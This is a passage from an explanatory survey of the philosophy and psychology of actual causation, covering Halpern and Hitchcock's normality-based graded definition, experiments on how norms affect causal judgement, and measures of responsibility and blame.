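- cool: (0, 0, 0), the witness for the heat;
- watered: (1, 1, 0), the witness for the omission.

| View | Defended by | Ordering | Is the omission a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions are never causes | Helen Beebee, Michael Moore | cool ≻ actual ≻ watered | no |
| Omissions are genuine causes | David Lewis, Jonathan Schaffer | cool ≡ watered ⪰ actual | yes, as much as the heat |
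| Omissions have a secondary status | Phil Dowe, Ned Hall | cool ≻ watered ⪰ actual | yes, but less than the heat |
| It depends on what the neighbor was supposed to do | Sarah McGrath | watered ⪰ actual only if she was supposed to water them | only if she was supposed to water them |

If omissions are causes, all the other neighbors also caused the flowers to die. On McGrath's view, a promise or a standing agreement to water each other's flowers would distinguish one neighbor's omission from the others'. Livengood described a neighbor who had agreed to water the flowers but was known to be so unreliable that nobody expected her to, and asked whether she could escape responsibility by being habitually negligent. Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that people would blame her just as much morally but would see her as less of a cause, because some of the responsibility would shift to the homeowner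 for choosing her.

They also suggest that someone could hold the second view without making the cool and watered worlds equally normal, by taking the gap between them to be small. But a partial preorder doesn't represent the size of a gap. Without a tie, the second and third views have the same ordering, and distinguishing them would require numbers.

The framework can represent these views but does not explain them. Moore, for example, thinks omissions cannot be causes because causes are events and absences are not. To represent his view, the framework must rank a parent who never feeds a child as more normal than one who does, which Moore need not believe. In this case "normal" means little more than "not eligible to be a cause".

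### Chains and later agents

Halpern and Hitchcock illustrate weakening along a chain with *Regina v. Faulkner* (1877), an Irish case. In their telling, a lit match on a ship set fire to a cask of rum, the ship burned, Lloyd's suffered a large insurance loss, and a ruined insurance executive killed himself. His widow sued, and the court held that lighting the match was not a cause of his death in the legal sense. (The reported case was in fact a criminal appeal by a sailor convicted of arson, so the suicide and the lawsuit are best taken as an illustration.)

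Each step of the chain needs the previous step and one further circumstance:

- the rum ignites if someone lights a match and there is rum nearby;
- the ship is destroyed if the rum ignites and there is other flammable material nearby;
- Lloyd's suffers a loss if the ship is destroyed and Lloyd's has insured it;
- the executive kills himself if Lloyd's suffers a loss and he is mentally unstable.

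The match and the four further circumstances are all atypical, so the actual world has five atypical values. The best witness for a link makes as many of these values typical as the test allows. For the match, only the match itself can change, because it would not lead to the suicide if any one of the other circumstances were missing. For the loss at Lloyd's, everything before it can change.

| Candidate cause of the suicide | Atypical circumstances left in the best witness |
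|---|---|
| Someone lights the match | rum, flammable material, insurance, instability |
| The rum ignites | flammable material, insurance, instability |
| The ship is destroyed | insurance, instability |
| Lloyd's suffers a loss | instability |

Each later link has a more normal witness, so it is a better cause. The match is still a cause, since its witness has one fewer atypical value than the actual world. A link is a worse cause the more unusual conditions it needs to produce the effect. Length alone does not weaken a chain, so in a long row of dominoes standing in ordinary conditions, the first would be as good a cause as the last. Lewis called causes that need many unusual conditions "sensitive". In his example, he writes a letter of recommendation that gets one candidate a job, so other candidates go to different universities. One of them meets a spouse there, and they have a child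 who later dies. Lewis accepted that the letter was a cause of the death.

The method works for the loss at Lloyd's only because the updated definition allows us to switch off the earlier links. Halpern says that the normality clause applies without change to the modified definition, but that definition only allows us to freeze earlier links at their actual values. In its witness for the loss, the ship has burned and Lloyd's has insured it, yet there is no loss. The missing loss violates an equation and makes nothing else more typical, so the witness is less normal than the actual world. The loss is then not a cause of the suicide, although the match still is.

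Beckers and Vennekens (2015), in *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic*, give an example that raises the same problem for the updated version. Their variables are abstract, but the equations would fit a device that releases an antidote (G) whenever it detects poison (P), so that G = P and the victim's survival is VS = max(G, 1 − P). Poison is rare, but here it is present, and the antidote saves the victim. The only witness for the antidote has poison in the cup and a device that fails to respond, which is less normal than what happened. Under this version, the antidote is therefore not a cause of survival, even though the victim would have died without it. Beckers and Vennekens call the result absurd. They trace it to the clause, which treats a broken equation as abnormal even though an intervention breaks an equation by design.

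Legal cases with a second wrongdoer suit the graded definition better. If Anne negligently spills gasoline and Bob carelessly throws a cigarette into it, the law treats Anne's negligence as a cause of the fire, but not if Bob throws the cigarette maliciously. Halpern and Hitchcock rank carelessness as the most typical of these faults, then negligence, then malice. Anne's witness still contains Bob's fault, and Bob's witness still contains Anne's. Anne is therefore the better cause when Bob is careless, and Bob is the better cause when he is malicious, although Anne did the same thing in both cases. Unlike the law, however, the definition still counts Anne as a cause when Bob is malicious, though a lesser one.

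### Objective equations and a normative ordering

Halpern and Hitchcock defend a "division of labor" between the equations and the normality ordering. The equations represent patterns of dependence that one could in principle test by intervening on the system. The ordering represents norms and other contextual factors that also affect judgments of actual causation. It never changes which counterfactuals are true, so two people can agree on all of them and still disagree about what caused an outcome.

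Halpern and Hitchcock expect critics to say that their account makes causation subjective, socially constructed, value-laden, context-dependent and vague. They accept that actual causation has all these features, but deny that this is a problem. They say we should look for objectivity in the equations. Actual causation, in their view, is a specialized notion that people use after the fact, especially to assign moral or legal responsibility. They think philosophers confuse it with causation in general partly because ordinary language uses the verb "cause" for both.

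Many philosophers hold instead that actual causation is as objective as the dependence it is built on, and that only the choice of which causes to mention depends on our interests. John Stuart Mill held that the real cause of an event is all of its conditions together, and that we have no right to call just one of them the cause. Lewis acknowledged that people pick out "the" cause, but said he had nothing to say about the "principles of invidious discrimination" they use. Hall holds that in the egalitarian sense of "cause", a full list of the causes of a forest fire must include the oxygen and the dry wood.

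Halpern and Hitchcock accept that there is an objective causal structure and that our interests affect which causes we select, but they think actual causation depends on our interests too. One reason is practical. Hitchcock and the philosopher Joshua Knobe had argued that people single out causes to identify what to change, and a notion of actual causation that counted the oxygen as a cause of a fire would be of little use for that. The other reason is that the considerations that lead people to choose the match over the oxygen also distinguish cases whose equations have the same form.

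The egalitarian explanation is more convincing for the oxygen than for the antidote. Someone who calls the match the cause will usually admit, if pressed, that the fire also needed the oxygen. But someone who denies that the unneeded antidote saved the victim will not change their mind when reminded of it, because the victim would have lived without it. An egalitarian who relies on the equations alone must either accept that the antidote was a cause or find a better model. Halpern and Hitchcock have the opposite difficulty, because their clause treats both cases alike, so the oxygen does not count as a cause at all.

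Their definition also gives the modeler a great deal of freedom in choosing the ordering. Halpern admits in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) that a modeler can defeat any claim of causation by making the actual world more normal than every possible witness. He thinks psychology and law limit this freedom. Psychologists have found that frequency, morality and convention affect what people regard as normal. Legislation can set a standard for seat belts, a contract can set one for its parties, and the standard in negligence law is what a reasonable person would have done. If a seat belt that meets the legal standard breaks in an extreme crash and the occupant dies, the court will attribute the death to the crash. These limits are real in a courtroom, where the judge has already said which norms apply, but weaker elsewhere, as the four orderings for the neighbor show.

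Beckers and Vennekens also object to using a single ordering for both frequency and rules, which can conflict. In a story from Knobe and Fraser's experiment on causal judgment, professors regularly take pens that only administrative staff are allowed to take, so a professor taking a pen is typical in frequency but atypical under the rules. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that people often use one kind of norm as a stand-in for the other. They concede that this can do harm, as when schools once forced left-handed children to write with their right hands, apparently because most people do. Beckers and Vennekens instead use two sets of probabilities, an ordinary one for events and another for how things ought to go.

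### Causes that are typical

An anonymous referee of *Graded Causation and Defaults* worried that the definition could never count a typical event as a cause if its absence would be atypical. Suppose a dam holds during abnormally heavy rain and a town escapes a flood. The dam's breaking is atypical, so its holding seems not to be a cause of the town's escape. Halpern and Hitchcock answer that whether a break is atypical can depend on the rain. A break would not be atypical in such heavy rain, so the world where the dam breaks can be as normal as the actual one.

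The same answer could work for the device that releases an antidote, if such devices often fail when there is poison. But it would not work if the device is very reliable, and the more reliable the device is, the less it counts as a cause of the victim's survival. The answer also does not work for a gardener who always waters her plants. No unusual circumstance makes it normal for her to neglect them, so by this definition her watering is not a cause of their survival.

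Ian Rosenberg and Clark Glymour discuss the gardener in their review of Halpern's 2016 book. Halpern's remedy there is to rely on the grading instead of the threshold, which excludes the gardener's watering as a cause. Her failing to water the plants is more normal than the sun's failing to shine or the soil's having no nutrients, so her watering has the most normal witness and is the cause. But the threshold is needed to exclude the antidote in the coffee case. Without it, the antidote is again among the best causes of survival, because it has the same witness as the absence of poison and no other candidate has a better one.

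Atypical causes can fail the test too. In an example from Beckers and Vennekens, a contestant wins a car if a ten-sided die lands on 1. Otherwise, the contestant gets a hundred more throws and wins if none lands on 1. The first throw lands on 1. Without it, the chance of winning would have been about one in 38,000, so the first throw is clearly a cause. But in every world where the contestant loses, some later throw lands on 1, which is just as atypical as the winning throw. No losing world is at least as normal as the actual one, so there is no witness.

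The example also casts doubt on grading by the best witness. The most probable way to lose is for the second throw to land on 1 after a first throw that did not, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The total probability of losing, however, is almost 0.9. Grading by one witness at a time doesn't reflect this total. Beckers and Vennekens therefore sum over the witnesses, which requires a numerical measure.

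### A switch with both tracks blocked

In Hall's railway story, an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track. If the model records whether each track is blocked, the updated definition counts the flip as a cause of the train's arrival, because with the left-hand track blocked the train would arrive only if the engineer flipped the switch. Halpern and Hitchcock used the normality clause to exclude the flip as a cause, since both tracks are actually clear and a blocked track would be less normal.

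Schumacher pointed out in 2014 that the reply fails if both tracks are actually blocked. The train then does not arrive, whichever way the engineer sets the switch. But in the contingency where the left-hand track is clear, the train goes right and does not arrive if the engineer flips the switch, and otherwise goes left and arrives. The flip is therefore a cause of the train's not arriving under the updated definition. The normality clause does not exclude this contingency, because a clear track is more normal than a blocked one.

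Halpern answers with the modified definition, which does not allow the contingency because the left-hand track must stay as it actually was. The flip then makes no difference, whether both tracks are clear or both are blocked, so it is not a cause of the train's arriving or of its failing to arrive.

That settles the matter for full causes, but not for parts of causes. When both tracks are blocked, the train would have arrived if the engineer had not flipped the switch and the left-hand track had been clear. Neither change is enough alone, so the flip and the blocked left-hand track are a joint cause of the train's not arriving. The witness is more normal than the actual world, so the normality clause does not exclude this joint cause. If parts of causes count as causes, as Halpern's 2016 book suggests, Schumacher's problem returns.

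In Hall's own version, the variables record whether the train is on each track, and the flip is a full cause of the arrival even under the modified definition. Halpern therefore still needs the normality clause. In the witness, the train is not on the left-hand track although the switch is set to the left. This violates an equation, so he treats the witness as less normal than the actual world, and the flip no longer counts as a cause.

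The same reasoning could change the verdict on Suzy and Billy. The modified definition counts Suzy's throw as a cause because of a witness in which she does not throw, Billy does, and his rock does not hit the bottle. Billy's aim is perfect, so this witness also violates an equation. If that makes the world abnormal, Suzy's throw is not a cause, and the two throws are instead a joint cause. Halpern agrees that this verdict would be inappropriate, but says that the witness does not seem so abnormal.

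Rosenberg and Glymour find this reply ad hoc. In their review of Halpern's book, they compare it to the argument "I need it to be the case that p; therefore, p". The objection has force, because the equations for Hall's train have the same form as those for a preempted backup. The reply therefore works only if it is abnormal for a train to fail to take the track it was sent down but not for a perfect thrower to miss.

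The updated definition handles the case of Suzy and Billy more easily, because its witness can be a world where neither throws. But this works only if Billy's throwing is not typical. If a machine that always throws replaces him, a world where it doesn't throw is less typical in that respect, and Suzy's throw again has no suitable witness. Hall's theory has the same problem with the caretaker who opens a gate just before a reliable time lock would have opened it.

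Halpern's book also proposes ordering sets of contexts by normality, instead of single worlds. For Suzy's throw to be a cause, the set of contexts in which she does not throw and the bottle survives must be at least as normal as the set in which she throws and it shatters. Rosenberg and Glymour read this in terms of probability, so that her throw is a cause only if Billy probably does not throw or is a poor shot. If he is a poor shot, the story no longer has the reliable backup that made it a hard case.

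## Experiments on norms and causal judgement

The normality ordering was a response to cases with matching equations, but Halpern and Hitchcock also support it with experiments in which people's judgements about what caused an outcome change when a norm changes and the equations stay the same. In most of these experiments, participants read a short story, called a vignette, and rate how far they agree with a statement such as "Professor Smith caused the problem".

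### The missing pens

In 2006 Knobe argued that people more readily call an act a cause if it is forbidden. The philosopher Julia Driver suggested that unusualness might matter instead, since forbidden acts tend to be rare. Knobe and Ben Fraser tested this in 2008 with a story in which a permitted act and a forbidden one are equally common.

In the story, a receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors must buy their own. Both groups regularly take pens, although the receptionist keeps emailing the professors to remind them of the rule. One morning, Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later that day, the receptionist needs to write down an important message but has no pens left.

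Each participant rated one of two statements, that Professor Smith caused the problem or that the assistant did, on a scale from −3 (completely disagree) to 3 (completely agree). The average rating was 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant. Participants didn't have to choose between the two people, so a forced choice can't explain the gap.

Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, report the same study on a scale from 1 to 7, with averages of 5.2 for the professor and 2.8 for the assistant. Subtracting 4 converts these to 1.2 and −1.2, so the two reports give the same figure for the assistant but different figures for the professor, one of which is presumably an error. Either way, participants agreed that the professor caused the problem and disagreed that the assistant did.

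Justin Sytsma, Jonathan Livengood and David Rose repeated the study on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. They also ran a version in which the professor was allowed to take a pen, as Halpern and Hitchcock describe it. The numbers in brackets in the table are the averages on the original scale.

| Version | Professor | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Knobe and Fraser, professor breaks the rule | 2.2 | −1.2 |
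| Repeat, professor breaks the rule | 4.05 (0.05) | 2.51 (−1.49) |
| Repeat, professor permitted | 3.0 (−1.0) | 3.53 (−0.47) |

The effect reappeared in the repeat, but the gap between the professor and the assistant was less than half as large. Participants were on average neutral about whether the professor caused the problem, and the gap came mainly from their disagreeing that the assistant did. The description "permitted" may also be too strong. *Two types of typicality* (Sytsma, Livengood and Rose, 2012) describes versions that leave out the rule, so participants could have assumed one of their own.

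### What the graded definition predicts for the pens

Let PT be 1 if the professor takes a pen, AT be 1 if the assistant does, and PO be 1 if the receptionist has a problem. The problem needs both acts, so PO = min(PT, AT). Both acts are but-for causes, and every version of the HP definition counts both. The grades depend on how the witnesses, written as (PT, AT, PO), compare with the actual world (1, 1, 1):

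1. The witness for the professor is (0, 1, 0). The professor now obeys the rule and nothing else has become less typical, so this world is more normal than the actual one.
2. The witness for the assistant is (1, 0, 0). The professor still breaks the rule. If taking a pen and leaving it are equally typical for an assistant, this world is as normal as the actual one, and the assistant is a cause. If taking one is more typical, as the story says, the world is less normal than the actual one, and the assistant is not a cause at all.

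Either way the professor is the better cause, which matches both the original study and its replication. The prediction requires the rule to outweigh frequency, because professors in the story typically take pens too. An ordering based on frequency alone would make both witnesses less normal than what happened, so the problem would have no cause. Halpern and Hitchcock learn from the participants which norm prevails and put it into the ordering.

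Without the rule, the equation and the witnesses stay the same, but neither witness is more normal than the other. The professor is therefore no longer the better cause, and the two ratings should move closer together. As predicted, the professor's rating fell by 1.05 and the assistant's rose by 1.02. The rise is more interesting because the assistant's act had not changed. Halpern and Hitchcock infer that people judge a cause partly by comparing it with competing causes, as the definition does.

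The definition only ranks causes, so it doesn't predict the size of these changes. It also doesn't explain why both ratings fell below neutral without the rule, since two but-for causes tied for best should presumably both get some agreement. People may take "X caused the problem" to mean that X caused it more or less alone, which would lower both ratings when the two people rank equally as causes.

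Halpern and Hitchcock allow the definition to use a norm only if one can tell whether somebody broke it before deciding what caused the outcome. The department's policy on pens meets this condition, but a rule against causing problems does not, because applying that rule requires the causal judgment it is supposed to help explain.

### Wires, a drug and an unoiled machine

People blame the professor in the pen study, and that blame could explain their causal judgements without any appeal to normality. Hitchcock and Knobe therefore looked for cases in which something violates a norm but nobody is to blame for the outcome. They gave a questionnaire to 3,422 people, including 327 who were philosophy professors or had doctorates in philosophy. Each participant read eleven vignettes, two of which bear on this question.

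One experiment concerns a norm of proper functioning, a standard for how a machine or organ is meant to work. A machine short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch its battery at the same time. Only the black wire is meant to touch the battery, but one day both do. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave an average of 4.9 to the statement that the red wire's contact caused the short circuit and 2.7 to the same statement about the black wire. The philosophers gave 5.3 and 3.5. The equation for the short circuit is again the minimum of two variables, and only the red wire is out of place, so its contact is the better cause under the graded definition.

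In the other vignette, a hospital patient can receive a drug only if a pharmacist and a doctor both sign. The pharmacist signs as a matter of routine. The doctor signs despite a hospital policy against using the drug for this condition, and the patient recovers without side effects. Participants rated the doctor's decision as a cause of the recovery at 3.9 and the pharmacist's at 2.5. Nobody is to blame for a recovery, yet breaking the policy still raised the doctor's rating. But 3.9 is just below the midpoint, so the doctor only beat the pharmacist, and participants didn't on the whole agree that the doctor's decision caused the recovery. (The paper also gives 5.3 and 3.5 for the philosophers here. Its test statistic would then require a wider spread of answers than a seven-point scale allows, so these two figures are probably a copying error.)

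An earlier experiment by Knobe, which Hitchcock and Knobe also describe, has the same form but involves omissions. Lauren's job is to oil a factory machine and Jane's is not. Neither woman oils it, and it breaks down. Thirty-five people rated each woman as the cause on a scale from 0 to 6. Lauren's average rating was 3.34 and Jane's was 0.37. The result fits McGrath's view of omissions such as the neighbor's.

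### How one person's wrongdoing lowers another's rating

In *Carter v. Towne* (1870), a man sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt hid it where they knew the child could find it, and the child found it and was injured. The court held that the seller did not cause the injury, because the mother and aunt had been negligent. In *Causal superseding*, Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues (2015) give that name to cases in which one agent's violation of a norm makes another agent seem less of a cause.

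They ran four online experiments. In each, one person or event stayed the same across versions while the other either broke a norm or did not. The table shows the average agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, that the unchanged person or event was the cause, in stories where the outcome needed both.

| Unchanged cause | What varied | Recruited | No violation | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sue buys one of a pair of bookends | Bill buys the other or steals it | 60 | 4.40 | 3.37 |
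| Suzy logs in to a computer at 9 | Billy may log in then or must not | 120 | 4.12 | 2.13 |
| Suzy enters an office with a motion detector | Billy may enter then or must not | 240 | 4.11 | 2.46 |
| A coin lands heads in a game | Alex needs a likely or an unlikely dice roll | 120 | 5.19 | 2.88 |

In the bookend experiment, Kominsky and colleagues meant the outcome, owning the pair, to be neutral, but participants thought it much worse when Bill had stolen his bookend. Participants could have denied that Sue caused the outcome in order to clear her of blame. So in the computer experiment the researchers also varied the outcome. When two people logged in at once, the system deleted either important customer information or emails containing dangerous viruses. Suzy's causal rating fell even when the outcome was good, from 4.27 when Billy was allowed to log in to 2.90 when he was not. A wish to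 excuse her would not explain this drop, because she needed no excuse for a good outcome.

Kominsky and colleagues reject the idea that people share out a fixed amount of causation, so that whatever Billy gains Suzy must lose. The fall and the nearly equal changes for the professor and the assistant might suggest this, but they point out that in earlier studies people held each of several necessary causes fully responsible for the outcome. Superseding also disappeared when either person's act would have been enough.

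Their own explanation uses sufficiency. When Billy breaks a rule, people readily imagine him obeying it. Suzy would then still log in but nothing would be deleted, so her act was enough only because of his. The more easily people think of situations in which her act would not have been enough, the less of a cause she seems.

The graded definition gives the same result in a different way. In Suzy's witness Billy still logs in, as he does in the actual world, so his breaking the rule doesn't change how normal her witness is compared with the actual world. But it makes his witness more normal than hers, so Suzy ranks lower as a cause only in comparison with Billy.

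### Common, forbidden and habitual acts

The coin and dice experiment is the cleanest test of how frequency affects causal judgement when no rules are involved. Alex wins if a coin lands heads and the total of two dice is high enough. The total must be above 2 in one version (probability 35/36) and above 11 in the other (probability 1/36). People were much less inclined to say that Alex won because of the coin when the required roll was improbable. The graded definition predicts this, because a world without such an unlikely roll is far more normal than the actual one.

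The evidence on people's behavior is different. Craig Roxborough and Jill Cumby (2009) changed the pen story so that assistants rarely take pens. They expected the assistant to seem more of a cause, but the rating did not differ significantly from the assistant's rating in Knobe and Fraser's study. They then compared the professor's ratings in the two studies, found a difference, and concluded that frequency mattered after all. Sytsma and colleagues distrusted this comparison because the participants were students in two countries and one study had only 18 of them.

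Sytsma and colleagues also distinguished two senses of "typical". If few professors smoke during seminar breaks but Professor Madeup always does, her smoking is atypical for the group but typical for her. They varied the two kinds of typicality separately in six online studies.

| Study | Participants | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 151 | how common the act was in each group, with the rule about pens | no effect |
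| 2 | 183 | the same, without the rule | no effect |
| 3 | 216 | each person's own habits, with the rule | habitual takers rated higher |
| 4 | 167 | the same, without the rule | habitual takers rated higher |
| 5 | 198 | each person's habits, in a rewritten story | habitual takers rated higher |
| 6 | 760 | both kinds of typicality, in 16 versions | only personal habits mattered |

They rewrote the story for study 5 because hours passed in the earlier version between the taking of the pens and the missed message. Participants might have supposed that other people, or the habitual takers themselves, had taken more pens in that time. The effect of habit remained after the change.

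Study 1 failed to replicate Roxborough and Cumby's finding with a larger sample, but study 3 is a more serious problem for the graded definition. Under that definition, an act that is typical for someone should be a worse cause, because the world in which they refrain is less normal. Participants instead judged typical acts to be better causes. They even rated the assistant as more of a cause than the professor when the assistant habitually took pens with permission and the professor broke the rule for once. A defender could say that habitual takers break an unwritten rule about using shared supplies sparingly, but this would save the prediction only by choosing the norm after seeing the ratings.

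In *Following the FAD*, Livengood, Sytsma and Rose accept that definitions of causation should fit ordinary judgments. But they argue that definitions built on defaults, typicality and normality fail to do so in some simple cases, because they give too little priority to rules about what people ought to do.

Knobe still defends a single notion of normality. In the abstract of a lecture scheduled for January 2026 and announced on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, he proposes that ordinary judgments of normality mix how frequent something is with how good it is, and applies this to causation, innateness and disease. This would suit Halpern and Hitchcock, who use one ordering for both. But Knobe would have to explain why frequency affects judgments about dice but not about a group of professors.

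### Which alternatives come to mind

Hitchcock and Knobe explain the norm effect through counterfactual thinking. When something abnormal happens, people imagine something more normal in its place, and if the outcome would then have been different, they call the abnormal event a cause. When something normal happens, they may never consider its absence, even if that would also have changed the outcome. People more easily imagine the professor not taking a pen than the assistant not taking one, so the professor seems more of a cause.

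Kahneman and Miller observed that people imagining how an outcome could have been avoided tend to change what was unusual rather than what was routine. In an experiment by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, a man named Jones dies when a teenager on drugs runs a red light and hits his car. In one version Jones left work early, and in the other he took an unusual route home. Participants completed a sentence beginning "if only". Those who read the first version tended to wish he had left at his regular time, and those who read the second tended to wish he had taken his regular route.

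The tendency also helps people identify what to change, which Hitchcock and Knobe consider the purpose of singling out causes. Suppose a journal rejects a paper because its reviewer allows the word "and" only three times per page. The author could have prevented the rejection by asking for another reviewer or by avoiding the word. But changing the reviewer would help with papers in general, while avoiding "and" helps only with this reviewer. Similarly, moving the red wire restores the machine to its design, whereas moving the black one may create new faults. With moral norms, it is better to stop the professor from doing wrong than to inconvenience the assistant.

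There is some direct evidence for the mental step. According to *Cause and Burn*, Phillips, Luguri and Knobe (2015) found that the effect of the rule about pens was statistically mediated by people's judgments of whether things would have been different if the professor had not taken one. This fits the explanation, but it can't by itself show that the counterfactual judgment comes first.

This explanation most favors putting normality in a definition. Hitchcock and Knobe argue that a concept treating all but-for causes alike would add nothing to the equations. An egalitarian can accept all the psychology and reply that the concept is useful even without norms, since it distinguishes Suzy's throw from Billy's.

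The ratings don't settle this dispute, because in the stories about pens, wires and computers both candidates are but-for causes. The ratings show that people rank causes, which an egalitarian also expects. The dispute is over whether normality can rule out an event like the unneeded antidote as a cause altogether, and none of these stories tests that.

### Blame and excuses

The psychologist Mark Alicke argues that a wish to blame distorts causal judgment. In his 1992 experiment, as described in The Psychologist, a driver has an accident while speeding home to hide either an anniversary present or cocaine. People see him as more of a cause of the accident when he is hiding cocaine, though he breaks the same speed limit in both versions and his motive doesn't affect how the cars collide. John Turri and Peter Blouw (2014) describe the reverse bias, in which people avoid calling someone a cause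 if they think the person blameless, such as a driver whose accelerator jams.

Blame explains the driver case well, since a normality ordering that ranks only the speeding would yield the same verdict for both versions. It does not explain the cases of the red wire, the patient's recovery or the deleted viruses, where nobody is to blame for the outcome. Kominsky and colleagues don't deny that motivation affects causal judgments. They argue only that superseding needs a further explanation, and their results support that claim.

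To the extent that Alicke is right, normality should stay out of a definition, because the ratings reflect mistakes, as Blanchard and Schaffer suspected. Rose (2016), in *Folk intuitions of actual causation*, goes further and presents experiments meant to show how and where ordinary people go wrong about actual causation. But the HP definitions also rely on intuitions, such as the one about Suzy and Billy. A critic who discards the ratings for pens but wants to keep the rest of the theory must explain why those intuitions are more trustworthy.

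### "Cause" as accountability

Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann (2016) attribute the effect to how participants interpret the question rather than to how they reason about causes. "Did the professor cause the problem?" can mean either "Did the professor's act contribute to the problem?" or "Is the professor accountable for it?" If participants interpret it the second way, their answers will follow the norm even if the norm doesn't affect their view of what contributed to the outcome.

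*Causation and norms of proper functioning* mentions two findings that favor the accountability reading. Moral violations changed judgments about agents but not about inanimate objects, and the change depended on what the agents knew. Judgments of accountability would follow this pattern, since people excuse those who could not have known better. The paper nevertheless defends the counterfactual explanation, relying in part on norms of proper functioning. An object can malfunction even though it can't act immorally, and being out of place was enough to raise the red wire's causal rating. One could still call the wire "responsible" for the short circuit, but not say that anyone should hold it accountable.

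Kirfel and Phillips (2022) adapted earlier experiments on norms, varying whether the agents knew they were breaking a norm while keeping the act the same. The violation's effect on causal judgements depended largely on that knowledge, as one would expect if people are judging accountability or blame. But people were also less likely to consider an alternative to the act when the agent was ignorant, so the counterfactual explanation can accommodate the result as well.

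It can do so only if an act's normality depends on what the agent knew. In the pen case, the ordering would have to rank the professor's taking a pen as more normal if the emails had never arrived than if they had. Halpern and Hitchcock's definition allows such an ordering but does not require it.

If Samland and Waldmann are right, the pen study is not evidence about the relation that the HP definitions describe. One could then define causation without normality and develop a separate theory of accountability. To test either theory, an experiment would need a question that people can interpret only as about causation or only as about accountability. People can interpret "X caused the problem" in both ways.

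### Causation as responsibility

Sytsma, Livengood and Rose think the ordinary concept of causation is itself normative, at least when people apply it to agents. On this responsibility view, saying that someone caused an outcome is typically a way of saying that they are responsible for it, and there is no separate, purely descriptive meaning for participants to miss.

They derived their predictions about typicality from this view before running the six studies. Other people doing the same thing is a poor excuse, so how common an act is in a group shouldn't affect the rating. A person's own habits should, because a person who jaywalks every day seems more to blame for an eventual accident than one who did it once, since the habit made an accident more likely. Habit did raise the rating, which supports the view, since the other side expected unusual behavior to raise it. However, all six studies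 use versions of the pen story, and a habit of taking from a limited supply is an especially clear case of recklessness.

Moral responsibility can't explain the cases with wires or dice, and Sytsma and colleagues restrict their claim to agents. Anyone who accepts their view must either explain those cases separately, perhaps by counterfactual thinking, or extend responsibility to things that cannot act. The counterfactual explanation covers both agents and objects with one mechanism, but it has trouble accounting for the effect of habit.

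The responsibility view has a consequence for definitions of causation that neither side of the earlier debate wanted. If a definition is meant to capture what people mean when they say that someone caused something, it should include norms, but through facts about the agent, such as what they knew, were obliged to do and habitually did, rather than through a ranking of worlds by how normal they are. If it is meant to describe how one event brings about another, the ordinary use of "cause" for people is a poor guide, and the ratings for the professor and the assistant are irrelevant.

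## Numerical measures of how much something is a cause

The participants in these experiments marked a point on a scale. The HP definitions answer only yes or no, and Halpern and Hitchcock's graded definition puts causes in order without saying how far apart they are. Other researchers have proposed numbers. Three different quantities pass for a "degree of causation", and they can disagree about the same event:

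- **Rank by normality** orders causes by how normal their best witnesses are, as in Halpern and Hitchcock's definition.
- **Degree of responsibility** depends on how many other things would have had to be different for the effect to depend on the event.
- **Causal strength** measures how far the effect depends on the event across many imagined versions of the situation.

### Counting the changes

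Responsibility came first. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, built it on the original HP definition in 2004, because that definition treats a voter in a landslide and a voter in a close election alike. The degree of responsibility of X = x for φ is:

- 0 if X = x is not a cause of φ;
- 1/(k + 1) if it is, where k is the smallest number of other variables whose values must change to reach a contingency that satisfies AC2.

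In a 6–5 vote, any one of the winner's supporters could have reversed the result by switching. No other vote has to change, so k = 0 and each supporter has responsibility 1. In an 11–0 vote, one switch only makes the result 10–1. If five other people had switched, the count would have been 6–5 and each remaining vote would have been decisive, so k = 5 and each voter has responsibility 1/6. The modified definition also gives 1/6, because any six of the eleven votes form a joint cause and each vote is one of its six parts. In a 1001–0 vote, each voter has responsibility 1/501.

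*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that the measure agrees, at least qualitatively, with how people allocate responsibility. But it counts all changes equally. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern describes one voter who controls a block of eight votes and another who controls a smaller block. If the first voter may split the block 4–4, a single change makes the second voter decisive, so the second has responsibility 1/2. The second voter's responsibility would still be 1/2 if the first controlled 1,000 votes and the second only one.

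The measure also depends on what the underlying definition counts as a cause. In Livengood's election, which A wins by 17 votes to 2, each vote for A has responsibility 1/8. The votes for B have no responsibility if C is not on the ballot. If C is on the ballot, they count as causes of A's victory under a contingency with eight changes, so each has responsibility 1/9, almost as much as a vote for A.

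In the rock-throwing example, Suzy's degree of responsibility depends on which contingencies are permitted. Chockler and Halpern give her throw a responsibility of 1/2, because one change (Billy's not throwing) makes the shattering depend on it, and they give Billy's throw 0. In the five-variable model, however, the shattering depends on Suzy's throw if BH is held at its actual value of 0. This requires no changes, so k = 0 and her responsibility is 1. To get 1/2, the modeler must rule out the setting in which Billy throws accurately but fails to hit the bottle. Chockler and Halpern mention a variant of the definition that allows such restrictions.

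Responsibility is defined for situations in which everyone knows the facts. Chockler and Halpern define blame as an agent's average responsibility across the situations the agent considers possible before acting, weighted by their probability. For example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and nobody knows which. That marksman has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has blame 1/10.

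In the polluted river example, 80 kilograms of waste kill the fish, A dumps 100 and B dumps 60. Under the modified definition, B is not a cause of the fish's death but can still have some degree of blame. Suppose B thought A was equally likely to dump 0, 50 or 100 kilograms at the same time. B's waste would make the difference only if A dumped 50, so B's degree of blame is 1/3.

Responsibility does not help explain the pen study or the coin and dice example, because it does not depend on whether an event breaks a rule or is improbable. Each of two events has responsibility 1 if the outcome needs both, and 1/2 if either would be enough.

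### Necessity and sufficiency

The measure in Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, does take normality into account. It rests on a hypothesis about what people do when they judge a cause: they imagine the situation repeatedly, and more normal possibilities come to mind more often. For a candidate cause C of an effect E, one round goes as follows:

1. Draw whether C happens, according to its probability.
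2. If C does not happen in this draw, hold the other relevant events as they actually were and check whether E disappears. This tests whether C was necessary.
3. If C does happen, let the other events vary and check whether E occurs. This tests whether C is sufficient.

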